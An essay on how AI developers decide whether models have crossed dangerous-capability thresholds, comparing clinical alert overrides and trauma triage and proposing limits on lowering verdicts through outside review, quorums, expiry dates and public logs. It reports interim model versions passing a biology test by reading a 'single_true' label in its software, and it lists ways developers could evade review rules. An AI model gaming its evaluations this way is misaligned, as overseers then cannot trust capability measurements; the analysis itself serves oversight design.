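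Hospital software often checks a doctor's new prescription against the patient's allergies, kidney function and other medicines, and alerts the doctor if it finds a problem. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Clinicians commonly gave as reasons that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

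A high override rate doesn't by itself show that clinicians have stopped paying attention, since many alerts are pointless. Reviewers, usually pharmacists or doctors, later judged from 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate. The range is wide partly because the kinds of alert differ. Overrides of allergy alerts were mostly appropriate, while in some hospitals most overrides of kidney-function alerts were not.

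Even alerts about the most serious dangers can be mostly unnecessary. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts for "very severe" interactions at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them, and pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner caused half the alerts.

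*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* offers more worrying evidence. Clinicians accepted only 40% of 24,849 drug interaction alerts, even though their primary care practices had already screened out many of the unimportant ones. Reviewers then checked 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often and judged 32% inappropriate, though the share may well be lower among typical clinicians. Some of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

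The number of alerts seems to matter too. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research finding that clinicians' acceptance rate falls by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit. At that rate, if clinicians accepted 40% of first alerts, they would accept fewer than 10% of fifth ones. The drop is consistent with alerts wearing people out, but patients who set off many alerts may also set off more irrelevant ones.

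Hospital software can also show "hard-stop" alerts, which a doctor can't simply dismiss. These are the closest medical equivalent of a ban on downgrades. Poly and colleagues report that hard stops might reduce inappropriate overrides, but that hospitals need to choose them carefully. At the teaching hospital, for example, the software would have blocked almost 34,000 prescriptions if doctors had been unable to override any of the very severe alerts. Assuming the reviewed overrides were typical, pharmacists would have objected to only about 1,100 of those prescriptions.

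An AI developer makes only a few determinations a year, so its staff won't tire in quite the way a doctor does after dozens of alerts in a shift. But if a saturated test produced an alarm for every new model, they could reach the same conclusion as doctors who repeatedly see the blood thinner alert.

### Trauma triage, where guidelines accept many false alarms

Paramedics have to decide within minutes whether an injured person needs a specialised trauma centre or can go to an ordinary hospital. Undertriage is the share of seriously injured patients whom they take to an ordinary hospital, which corresponds to the miss rate. Overtriage is the share of patients with lesser injuries whom they take to a trauma centre, which corresponds to the false alarm rate.

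US trauma systems accept far more overtriage than undertriage. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives the targets as at most 5% undertriage and at most 35% overtriage. Systems accept this imbalance because missing a serious injury can be fatal, while an unnecessary trip to a trauma centre mostly wastes a specialised team's time. One major study found that seriously injured adults were 25% less likely to die within a year if a top-level trauma centre treated them.

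But the guidelines do limit false alarms, and the limit has become stricter. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®* notes that the American College of Surgeons lowered its accepted range for overtriage in 2014, from 30–50% to 25–35%. An upward-only rule for AI has no such ceiling, so it gives the developer no way to judge when there are too many false alarms.

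A guideline that favors caution evidently doesn't guarantee cautious decisions. In practice, trauma systems have kept to the limit on false alarms (overtriage) more often than the limit on misses (undertriage). A review that Newgard and colleagues cite found overtriage of 12% to 31% and undertriage of 14% to 34%. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* states that no inclusive trauma system in the world meets the recommended limits on undertriage while keeping overtriage acceptable.

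Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, studied 281,268 injured adults in Ontario between 2009 and 2020. Undertriage was 63.5% and overtriage was only 12.3%, yet 52.9% of the patients who went straight to a trauma centre had minor injuries. This happened because only 13% of all the patients were severely injured, so even a small share of the rest outnumbered them at the trauma centres.

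Trauma centre staff see the 52.9%, not the 12.3%. People who follow AI determinations will likewise notice what share of "reached" verdicts turn out to be wrong, and that share probably matters most for trust.

### False alarms that are only early

A false tornado warning usually involves no tornado, but a false alarm about an AI model slightly below a capability threshold is probably just early, because capabilities keep rising and one of the model's successors will soon reach the threshold if the trend holds. A developer that applies stronger safeguards too soon is then paying early for something it would have needed anyway. The mistake costs roughly the monthly price of the safeguards multiplied by the number of months they were early.

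How early a false alarm comes depends on how far the model is from the threshold and how fast capabilities are rising. If a model is 10 points short of the threshold on some index and new models gain 15 points a year, the alarm is eight months early. If the rate of progress doubles, it is four months early. So false alarms do less harm as progress speeds up, which is also when a developer has the least time to notice and correct a miss.

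Suppose that extra security and monitoring would cost a developer $20 million a month, and halting development would cost $500 million a month. Suppose also that either response would prevent $10 billion of expected harm if the model is over the threshold. The same cost comparison as for overrides then gives the minimum probability that the model is over the threshold for each response to be worthwhile.

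| Months until models reach the threshold | Cost of early security | Chance needed to justify it | Cost of an early halt | Chance needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $60 million | 0.6% | $1.5 billion | 13% |
| 12 | $240 million | 2.3% | $6 billion | 38% |
| 36 | $720 million | 6.7% | $18 billion | 64% |

These amounts are all invented, and a halt might well prevent more harm than extra security would. But the chance needed varies about a hundredfold across the table, so the same ban on downgrades could be sensible for one response and very wasteful for another.

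The table also understates the harm from halts caused by false alarms. While a developer has stopped development, its own models aren't getting any closer to the threshold, so the false alarm won't become true with time. The halt lasts until someone with the authority to end it finds evidence that the alarm was wrong. Under a strict upward-only rule, that evidence would have to come from a better test, and the harm would keep growing in the meantime.

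The argument works best for safeguards that protect the whole company, such as better security or logs of research activity. It works less well for safeguards on a single model, because a released model doesn't become much more capable, except through better tools. If a developer wrongly puts strict filters on a small, cheap model, the filters remain a burden for as long as the developer offers that model, even after its strongest models have passed the threshold.

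For one-time spending, the cost of a false alarm depends on whether a model ever reaches the threshold. If a developer builds a $100 million security system six months early, losing the use of that money costs it about $5 million at an interest rate of 10% a year. If no model ever reaches the threshold, the developer has wasted the whole $100 million.

The determinations of 2026 suggest that some leads are short. OpenAI took precautions with Astra less than four weeks before it declared that the model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. If Anthropic had treated the faster progress it measured in April as proof that its AI research threshold was reached, it would have raised the alarm about seven months before its declaration in November. At $20 million a month, that would have cost $140 million. The true lead may be longer, since the November declaration relied on models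 that Anthropic had not yet built in April. A lead is also much easier to measure afterwards than to predict.

### What early safeguards have cost so far

Anthropic put classifiers on Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, and a test of an earlier version gives some evidence of their drawbacks. In early 2025, the company's researchers ran that version on a sample of ordinary conversations. It raised the share of requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The average may hide a larger rise in refusals for biologists, whose legitimate questions are the most likely to resemble dangerous ones.

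The alarm over Opus 4 may also turn out to have been early rather than false. Anthropic later concluded that Claude Mythos 5 met its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. The company had started running the classifiers early partly to learn from using them on weaker models, and it could then use what it had learned.

The loss of trust is harder to measure. The best-known accusation that an AI developer raised a false alarm concerns GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company released only a smaller version at first, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading text on a large scale. Some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity. OpenAI called its decision an experiment that might prove mistaken, and argued that the field would eventually need norms for what to publish. In November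 it released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI was probably wrong about the danger of GPT-2 itself, but within a few years people were using much stronger models to write spam and fake reviews. The nine-month delay in releasing the full model did little harm. It gave critics an example to use against later warnings, but there is no good evidence on whether those warnings had less effect as a result.

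A developer can also reply that a reasonable policy should produce false alarms. If misses are so harmful that the developer acts on a 10% chance, about nine in ten such alarms will be false, so a series of false alarms doesn't show that the developer's judgment was poor. But outsiders can't tell a careful 10% estimate from a careless one unless the developer publishes its estimates beforehand, so that they can later check whether about one in ten of those alarms was right.

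### Graded responses and intermediate warning levels

The response to a doubtful case has to be smaller than the response to a clear one if most false alarms are to use few resources. The US triage guideline works this way. Its red category covers signs of high risk, such as a penetrating chest wound, and its yellow category covers moderate risk. Each category has its own recommendation about where to take the patient. A paramedic's own judgment is in the yellow category, so paramedics can raise the level of care because they are worried about a patient, but worry alone doesn't call for the strongest response.

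An AI developer could similarly set warning levels below its main threshold. Suppose the first level requires detailed logs, at $2 million a month, and the second requires the extra security from the earlier example, at $20 million a month. If the developer raises an alarm eight months early and goes straight to the extra security, the mistake costs $160 million. If it spends the first five months at the first level and the last three at the second, the mistake costs $70 million. But if the model has already reached the main threshold, it would have weaker protection for those first five months.

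Intermediate levels also change what counts as evidence. In biology, where developers can test only separate steps towards a weapon, they can conclude that a model is below the main threshold by pointing to one step it may be unable to do. A warning level could instead depend on results that developers can measure, such as how long volunteers take to complete a planning task or how often an expert has to correct the model. Strong results on some steps would then be enough to trigger a response.

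For AI research, a developer could set levels at 1.25, 1.5 and 2 times the normal pace of progress. Anthropic's central estimate in August 2026, just below two, would then have been well past the second level. Most safeguards would already have been in place, so much less would have depended on whether the right figure was slightly below or above two.

Developers already do something like this, but often without committing to it beforehand. Google, for example, has early alert thresholds. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but added protections against them anyway. That kept the label meaningful while allowing for doubt. But because Anthropic hadn't said in advance what evidence would lead to those protections, outsiders can't predict whether it would add them again for a similar model.

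Experts like the idea of thresholds for advanced AI but disagree about the details. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements. The experts generally favoured different types of threshold for different purposes, such as deciding whether a system needs more scrutiny, stronger safeguards or a pause in development. They were unsure how many levels there should be. The researchers didn't directly ask whether thresholds were a good idea, so the survey may overstate support for them.

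Adding levels has drawbacks. The 2011 version of the triage guideline had four steps, and the panel that revised it in 2021 reduced them to two categories because paramedics found the old format too complex. Developers have weeks rather than minutes to decide, so they could probably handle more levels, but people could dispute each extra boundary. The lowest level might also be triggered so often that people ignore it. Hospitals have tried ranking drug alerts by severity to avoid this problem, but *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes only single-site studies showing that such ranking is feasible.

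A developer can sometimes gain more by removing a bad trigger than by adding a level. At a Swiss trauma centre, one criterion called out the trauma team for all car and truck passengers in certain crashes. Researchers there calculated that dropping it would have avoided 257 unnecessary alarms and caused eight misses, so keeping it makes sense only if a miss is more than about 32 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer could make the same calculation for a test that is close to saturation, and stop using it as a trigger before testing the next model.

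## Ways to limit downgrades without banning them

No AI developer appears to have adopted a strict upward-only rule. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all base the final verdict on a judgment about the evidence as a whole, and none promises that this judgment will only add caution. Google DeepMind (2025), for instance, describes "holistic assessments" that build on its early-warning tests. But some policies limit downgrades in smaller ways, and developers could add other limits short of a ban.

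### What current policies and laws require

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to an upward-only rule. OpenAI runs automated tests and sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, ask for deeper research such as laboratory studies, or find that the model has not crossed it. OpenAI mentions the last option only when the automated tests "did not cross their indicative thresholds". Read strictly, this means someone has to gather more evidence before the committee can clear a high-scoring model, and the committee's opinion alone is not enough.

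The strict reading may be wrong, though. OpenAI introduces the options with "these can include", so the list may be incomplete, and it says determinations also reflect "holistic judgment". The company's leadership can also reject the committee's recommendation.

The framework sets clearer limits on relaxing safeguards than on overruling a test, for which it has no similar list of conditions. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protections, OpenAI may weaken its own only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly, and stays more protective than the other developer.

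OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the baseline requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. (The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.) OpenAI's document doesn't ban downgrades, which suggests that neither the Act nor the Code requires a ban. It does commit OpenAI to publishing material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days.

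OpenAI explains that some tests can help rule a capability out, but that passing them "does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached". If a model saturates such a test, the question therefore remains open, and an expert who then judges that the model is below the threshold hasn't overruled the test result.

Developers can also rewrite any limit they set for themselves. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the person who led Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of the policy, notes that the company could always revise its commitments. It also accepts Anthropic's responsibility for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast".

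### A higher standard of evidence for lowering

The mildest limit is to require stronger evidence for lowering a verdict than for raising one. If missing a capability is much worse than a false alarm, a developer should do this anyway.

In the invented example used earlier, 20% of models have reached the threshold. Of the 220 models with a test verdict of "reached", 140 have reached it and 80 have not. Of the 780 with a verdict of "not reached", 60 have reached it and 720 have not. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the verdict should be "reached" whenever the odds that the model has reached the threshold are better than 1 to 10.

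After a "not reached" result, the odds that the model is over the threshold are 1 to 12, and experts can justify raising the verdict with evidence just over 1.2 times as likely if the model is over the threshold as if it is below. After a "reached" result, the odds are 1.75 to 1, so experts need evidence at least 17.5 times as likely if the model is below the threshold to justify lowering the verdict. The experts in the example lowered 60% of the false alarms and 20% of the true ones, so they were only three times as likely to lower a verdict when the model was below the threshold, far short of the 17.5 required.

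But the people who want a downgrade usually also judge the strength of the evidence for it. A developer can make the rule harder to evade by specifying which kinds of evidence count instead of a required probability. It might accept a low score on a harder test or repeated failures on real research tasks, but not a general impression that the model isn't good enough. This would also exclude some correct impressions.

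### Reasons fixed before the results

A developer could also list, before testing, every reason that would justify setting aside a high score, such as that the model saw the answers in training or that it fails the same tasks when they are reworded. Anyone who later wanted a downgrade would have to show that one of these reasons applied.

OpenAI does something similar in the opposite direction when it accepts a model's risks, by recording the foreseeable conditions under which its justification "may no longer hold". Anthropic's February tests had a cutoff above which scores needed closer scrutiny, but the company hadn't specified what the scrutiny would have to find.

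The easiest way around this limit is to write a long list of acceptable reasons for a downgrade. If a developer lists ten reasons, and each has an independent 10% chance of seeming to apply to any given model, at least one will seem to apply about 65% of the time. Staff could also run the tests informally and then write reasons that suit the results. Giving the list to an outsider before the model finishes training would prevent most of this tailoring.

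However, nobody can foresee every genuine fault. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to find the one protein in a group of five that would bind to a target, without knowing that only one would. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that some interim versions of the model worked this out from a label in the test's software that contained "single_true". A rule needs a way to handle unexpected faults like this, and the obvious one is to ask someone who doesn't gain from the answer.

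### Outside review

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has itself found to be over the AI research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The reviewer may not have a financial interest in Anthropic and must be approved by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The reviewer receives an almost unredacted report within a week of the board receiving it and is asked to publish comments within 30 days.

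This clause does little to limit downgrades, because a verdict of "not reached" doesn't trigger the mandatory review. So a company that wrongly clears a model avoids the review that might have found the mistake. Even when there is a review, the reviewer can only comment, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision.

Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review of any report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that it had not done so for the August report. Mowshowitz thought the Trust should at least do so next time. Anthropic still gave METR the private version, apparently by choice. In 2025, according to METR, Anthropic had already shared the internal evidence behind its conclusion that Claude Opus 4 was below a higher autonomy threshold.

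Voluntary reviews have been useful. METR caught the miscounted survey answer in the February report and expected the company to revise the public version. But a developer that arranges reviews voluntarily can stop when it expects an unfavorable review.

Evidence would be a better trigger for review. Anthropic could require a review whenever a test result passes its cutoff, or whenever its estimate of the pace of progress exceeds, say, 1.6 times the baseline. The August estimate, just below two times the baseline, would have triggered a review regardless of which verdict the company preferred.

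A developer that needs an outside reviewer's approval may look for a friendly reviewer, allow too little time or access for a proper check, or control what the reviewer can publish. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5, which was not true of the other reports on METR's website. Anthropic's policy is better on this point because it lets reviewers publish their concerns as long as they protect confidential information.

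### Letting an independent body decide

A more ambitious proposal is for independent bodies to decide whether OpenAI's models have reached the company's thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it lets OpenAI produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

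The case for outside judgment is particularly strong here. If "several months" means six, OpenAI would make two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace before the second Critical condition was met. OpenAI, which would have to stop, also decides whether the condition has been met. In September 2026 it relied on tests it ran itself to find that Astra was below even the High threshold. One tested whether Astra could debug 41 real problems from OpenAI's research, and its score of 78% was below the indicative threshold. The system card includes outside tests of Astra in biology and cybersecurity, but none in the section on self-improvement.

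Under the proposal, OpenAI would also halt once METR's time horizon reached two months, roughly the time a good researcher might need to write a paper for a leading conference. This threshold is much more concrete than "superhuman", but nobody can measure it yet, because two months is more than 300 working hours and METR gives no precise estimates above 16 hours. Until someone builds a much harder set of tasks, an independent body would have to rely on judgment too.

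An outside body's judgment would be free of the company's commercial interests, but fear of blame for missing a dangerous capability might make it too cautious. It would also need to follow a published standard and give reasons for its decisions.

Anthropic accepts much of the argument for its whole industry, writing in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. No third party currently has authority over either company's determinations.

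### Quorums and expiry dates

Instead of asking outsiders, a developer could require more of its own people to agree to a downgrade than to an upgrade. For example, two of seven assessors might be enough to raise a verdict, while lowering one would take five.

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to separate the people who assess a model from those who build it, and the voters should come from the first group. Even then, an executive could pick agreeable voters, show them a one-sided summary or keep calling votes until one passed. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, so it could choose voters from that group at random and let them vote in secret. That would not help if the same evidence had misled all of them.

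An expiry date limits how long a mistaken downgrade can last. The verdict might return to "reached" after six months unless new tests supported the lower one. OpenAI has a weaker version of this rule, deciding every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It doesn't consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, or if it plans to release a stronger model within a month.

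Forced retesting creates a new opportunity for evasion, because a developer can keep testing until it gets the result it wants. With the 20-task test described earlier, a model exactly at the cutoff has a 2.1% chance of being cleared. If the developer uses new tasks each time, the chance that at least one attempt clears the model is about 10% after five attempts and 22% after 12. To prevent this, the developer should count all the attempts as one long test.

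A downgrade can also last past its expiry date if the developer reuses the argument for it on a newer model. Anthropic's strongest model in February was no longer its strongest in April. If the company had used an argument that expired in August to lower the February model's capability determination, it could have reused that argument for the newer model with a later expiry date. The expiry date should therefore apply to the argument, so that each later model gets only the time remaining.

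### A public log

A developer could keep a public log of each test verdict, any change to it, who made the change and why, and how likely that person thought it was that the model had reached the threshold. The developer would add later evidence, including results from running harder tests on old models. Banks already have to track how their overrides turn out.

Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to cover changes in safeguards since the last report, and whether some earlier decisions to use models internally still look reasonable in light of new information. It doesn't require the company to recheck old capability determinations in the same way.

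A log would take years to show whether one developer's downgrades were reliable. Six developers that each logged two downgrades a year and pooled their records would reach the 32 cases calculated earlier in less than three years. But a good pooled record wouldn't show that every developer had good judgment.

Staff could also easily evade the log by deciding that a success "doesn't really count" before they calculate the score, which would leave no downgrade to record. The log would therefore have to include the raw results and every exclusion. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside check on whether it has followed its own procedures, and the same reviewers could compare the log with the original files.

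### Asking everyone the same follow-up questions

The easiest limit to apply is on evidence from staff. If a developer asks some of them to reconsider their answers, it should ask all of them. Similarly, if staff check every success in the test transcripts for cheating, they should also check every failure for broken software.

Suppose that four of 16 employees believe a model could replace a junior researcher, 12 believe it couldn't, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. The developer will first count six positive answers, three of them mistaken. If it follows up only with those six employees, it will correct the three mistakes but miss the believer who ticked "no" by accident, and it will report three. If it follows up with everyone, it will report the correct number, four.

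Equal treatment doesn't help if the questions push people towards "no". Someone outside the model's team who doesn't know how each person first answered could ask the questions, and the developer could publish the counts from before and after. METR also recommended that Anthropic use a larger sample, more finely graded answers and different framing. These changes would improve the survey even if no one was trying to influence it.

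### Correcting a test and overruling it

Even a strict upward-only rule has to let developers correct faulty tests. Otherwise a company could have to maintain unnecessary safeguards for years because of a software bug. But developers could also use a supposed fault as a convenient excuse for a downgrade, so the rule has to distinguish correcting an error from overruling a valid result.

A test error means the test did not measure what its designers intended. For example, the grader may have marked wrong answers as right, or the model may have found the solutions online. People can usually demonstrate such a fault without discussing whether the model is dangerous. An expert who overrules a valid result, by contrast, accepts that the model earned its score but denies that the score means what the developer said it would mean.

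In 2025, Anthropic set aside Claude Sonnet 4's score on a saturated virology test. Its objection to the cutoff was sensible, but the test had worked as designed, so this was closer to overruling the test than to correcting an error in it.

OpenAI's tests of Astra include a good example of correcting a flawed test instead of discarding its result. Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser, but experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version. Astra did so in another 12 hours, so the original conclusion held.

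Corrections can also raise a score. OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may still know the answers. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the indicative threshold of 80%, but 90% with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI reports both scores. It had used the method for earlier models, so nobody could have chosen it to suit Astra's result.

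It helps to ask whether the developer would have made the same correction if doing so had raised the capability determination. A developer that looks for grading errors only after alarming results will gradually lower its scores, even if every error it finds is real.

If a test turns out to be worthless, its result is corrected to "no verdict" rather than "not reached", because a broken test gives no reason to think that a model is safe.

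Retiring a saturated test raises a similar problem. Astra exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of the four tests that OpenAI uses for the High level in biology, but OpenAI thought two of those three might be saturated. Without those two, Astra would have exceeded the threshold on only one of the two remaining tests. OpenAI was considering retiring both but still counted them, and it treated the model as High. Dropping them after seeing the scores could have weakened the case for caution without overruling any result.

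### A way to lift the verdict

Safeguards adopted because of doubt about a model's capabilities should end when that doubt is resolved. If a rule provides no way to lower a capability determination, the developer will be tempted to change the threshold.

Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. According to The Next Web, the company accepted in its August report that its models might give dangerous groups significant uplift, which the old wording was meant to address, but found that the models did not meet the new threshold. A ban on downgrades would have had no effect, because Anthropic changed the threshold itself and nobody lowered a verdict under the old definition.

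It is better to say in advance what evidence would justify a downgrade. OpenAI partly does this for Astra in biology, where it treats the model as High as a precaution and notes that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". These studies compare people's laboratory work with and without a model's help, so they measure the danger more directly than a quiz does. But OpenAI doesn't specify what result would be enough.

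A developer can lower its capability determination for a weaker model by comparing that model with one it has already cleared. For its strongest model, it can lower the determination only through harder tests or externally checked evidence.

### A sample rule

A short rule could combine several of these limits:

1. Before testing a model, the developer gives an outside reviewer its cutoffs and says what a result beyond each one will mean.
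2. Any two assessors can raise a verdict by giving written reasons.
3. Nobody at the company can lower a verdict, or discount evidence for "reached", on judgment alone. If no valid test rules the capability out, the developer treats the threshold as reached.
4. The developer can correct a faulty test if the reviewer agrees that it was faulty. It must then repeat the test and treat all results alike. If it can't repeat the test, the test gives no verdict.
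5. The reviewer can approve a lower verdict using evidence that it has gathered or checked itself, and must decide within 60 days of receiving that evidence.
6. Approval lasts six months, and newer models don't restart the clock.
7. The developer publishes the original result and every change to it.

One option is to let a company's own experts raise a capability determination but allow only outside reviewers to lower it. An engineer who has watched a model fail for months could still show the reviewer those failures as evidence for a downgrade.

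### The rule applied to Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic cleared Opus 4.6 after its follow-up conversations reduced the number of positive survey answers from five out of 16 to none. It had set no cutoff. If it had told a reviewer beforehand that three or more positive answers would prevent it from clearing the model, the five initial positive answers would have blocked a verdict of "not reached" under the sample rule.

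Anthropic could have argued that some employees had misread the question, which would count as a fault in the test. Under the rule, it could then have reworded the question and asked all 16 people again. A second survey might well have produced few positive answers, but METR's criticisms suggest that a reviewer would still have thought it weak evidence. Most of the automated tests could no longer rule out the capability either, so Anthropic would have had to treat the threshold as reached until outside evidence arrived.

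That evidence did arrive, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists it: METR's own time-horizon estimates for the model, early results from another test called MirrorCode, and impressions from the model's public use. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on such evidence, so it would probably have approved the lower verdict a few months after release.

The delay would have cost Anthropic very little, because it was already meeting the old threshold's requirements. At the invented figure of $20 million a month for extra security, a three-month delay would cost $60 million. If the verdict had also blocked the release, the cost could have been far higher, and some of the evidence needed to lift it might never have appeared, because METR relied partly on the model's months of public use. A rule that can stop a release therefore has to give reviewers enough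 access to reach a conclusion without evidence from public use.

In this case the rule would not have prevented a miss, since Opus 4.6 was almost certainly below the threshold. It would have stopped Anthropic from relying on a count of zero that it had reached by questioning only one side. The rule would help more with a later model that the five employees were right about. If one in ten of the blocked models had reached the threshold, the developer would pay $540 million for nine unnecessary delays for each miss it prevented. The rule would be worthwhile if three months of inadequate safeguards on that one model would do more than $540 million in harm.

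All of this depends on the cutoff of three. Anthropic expected many positive answers for a model over the threshold, so it might well have chosen a cutoff of eight. With only five positive answers, the company could then have cleared Opus 4.6 without following up with anyone.
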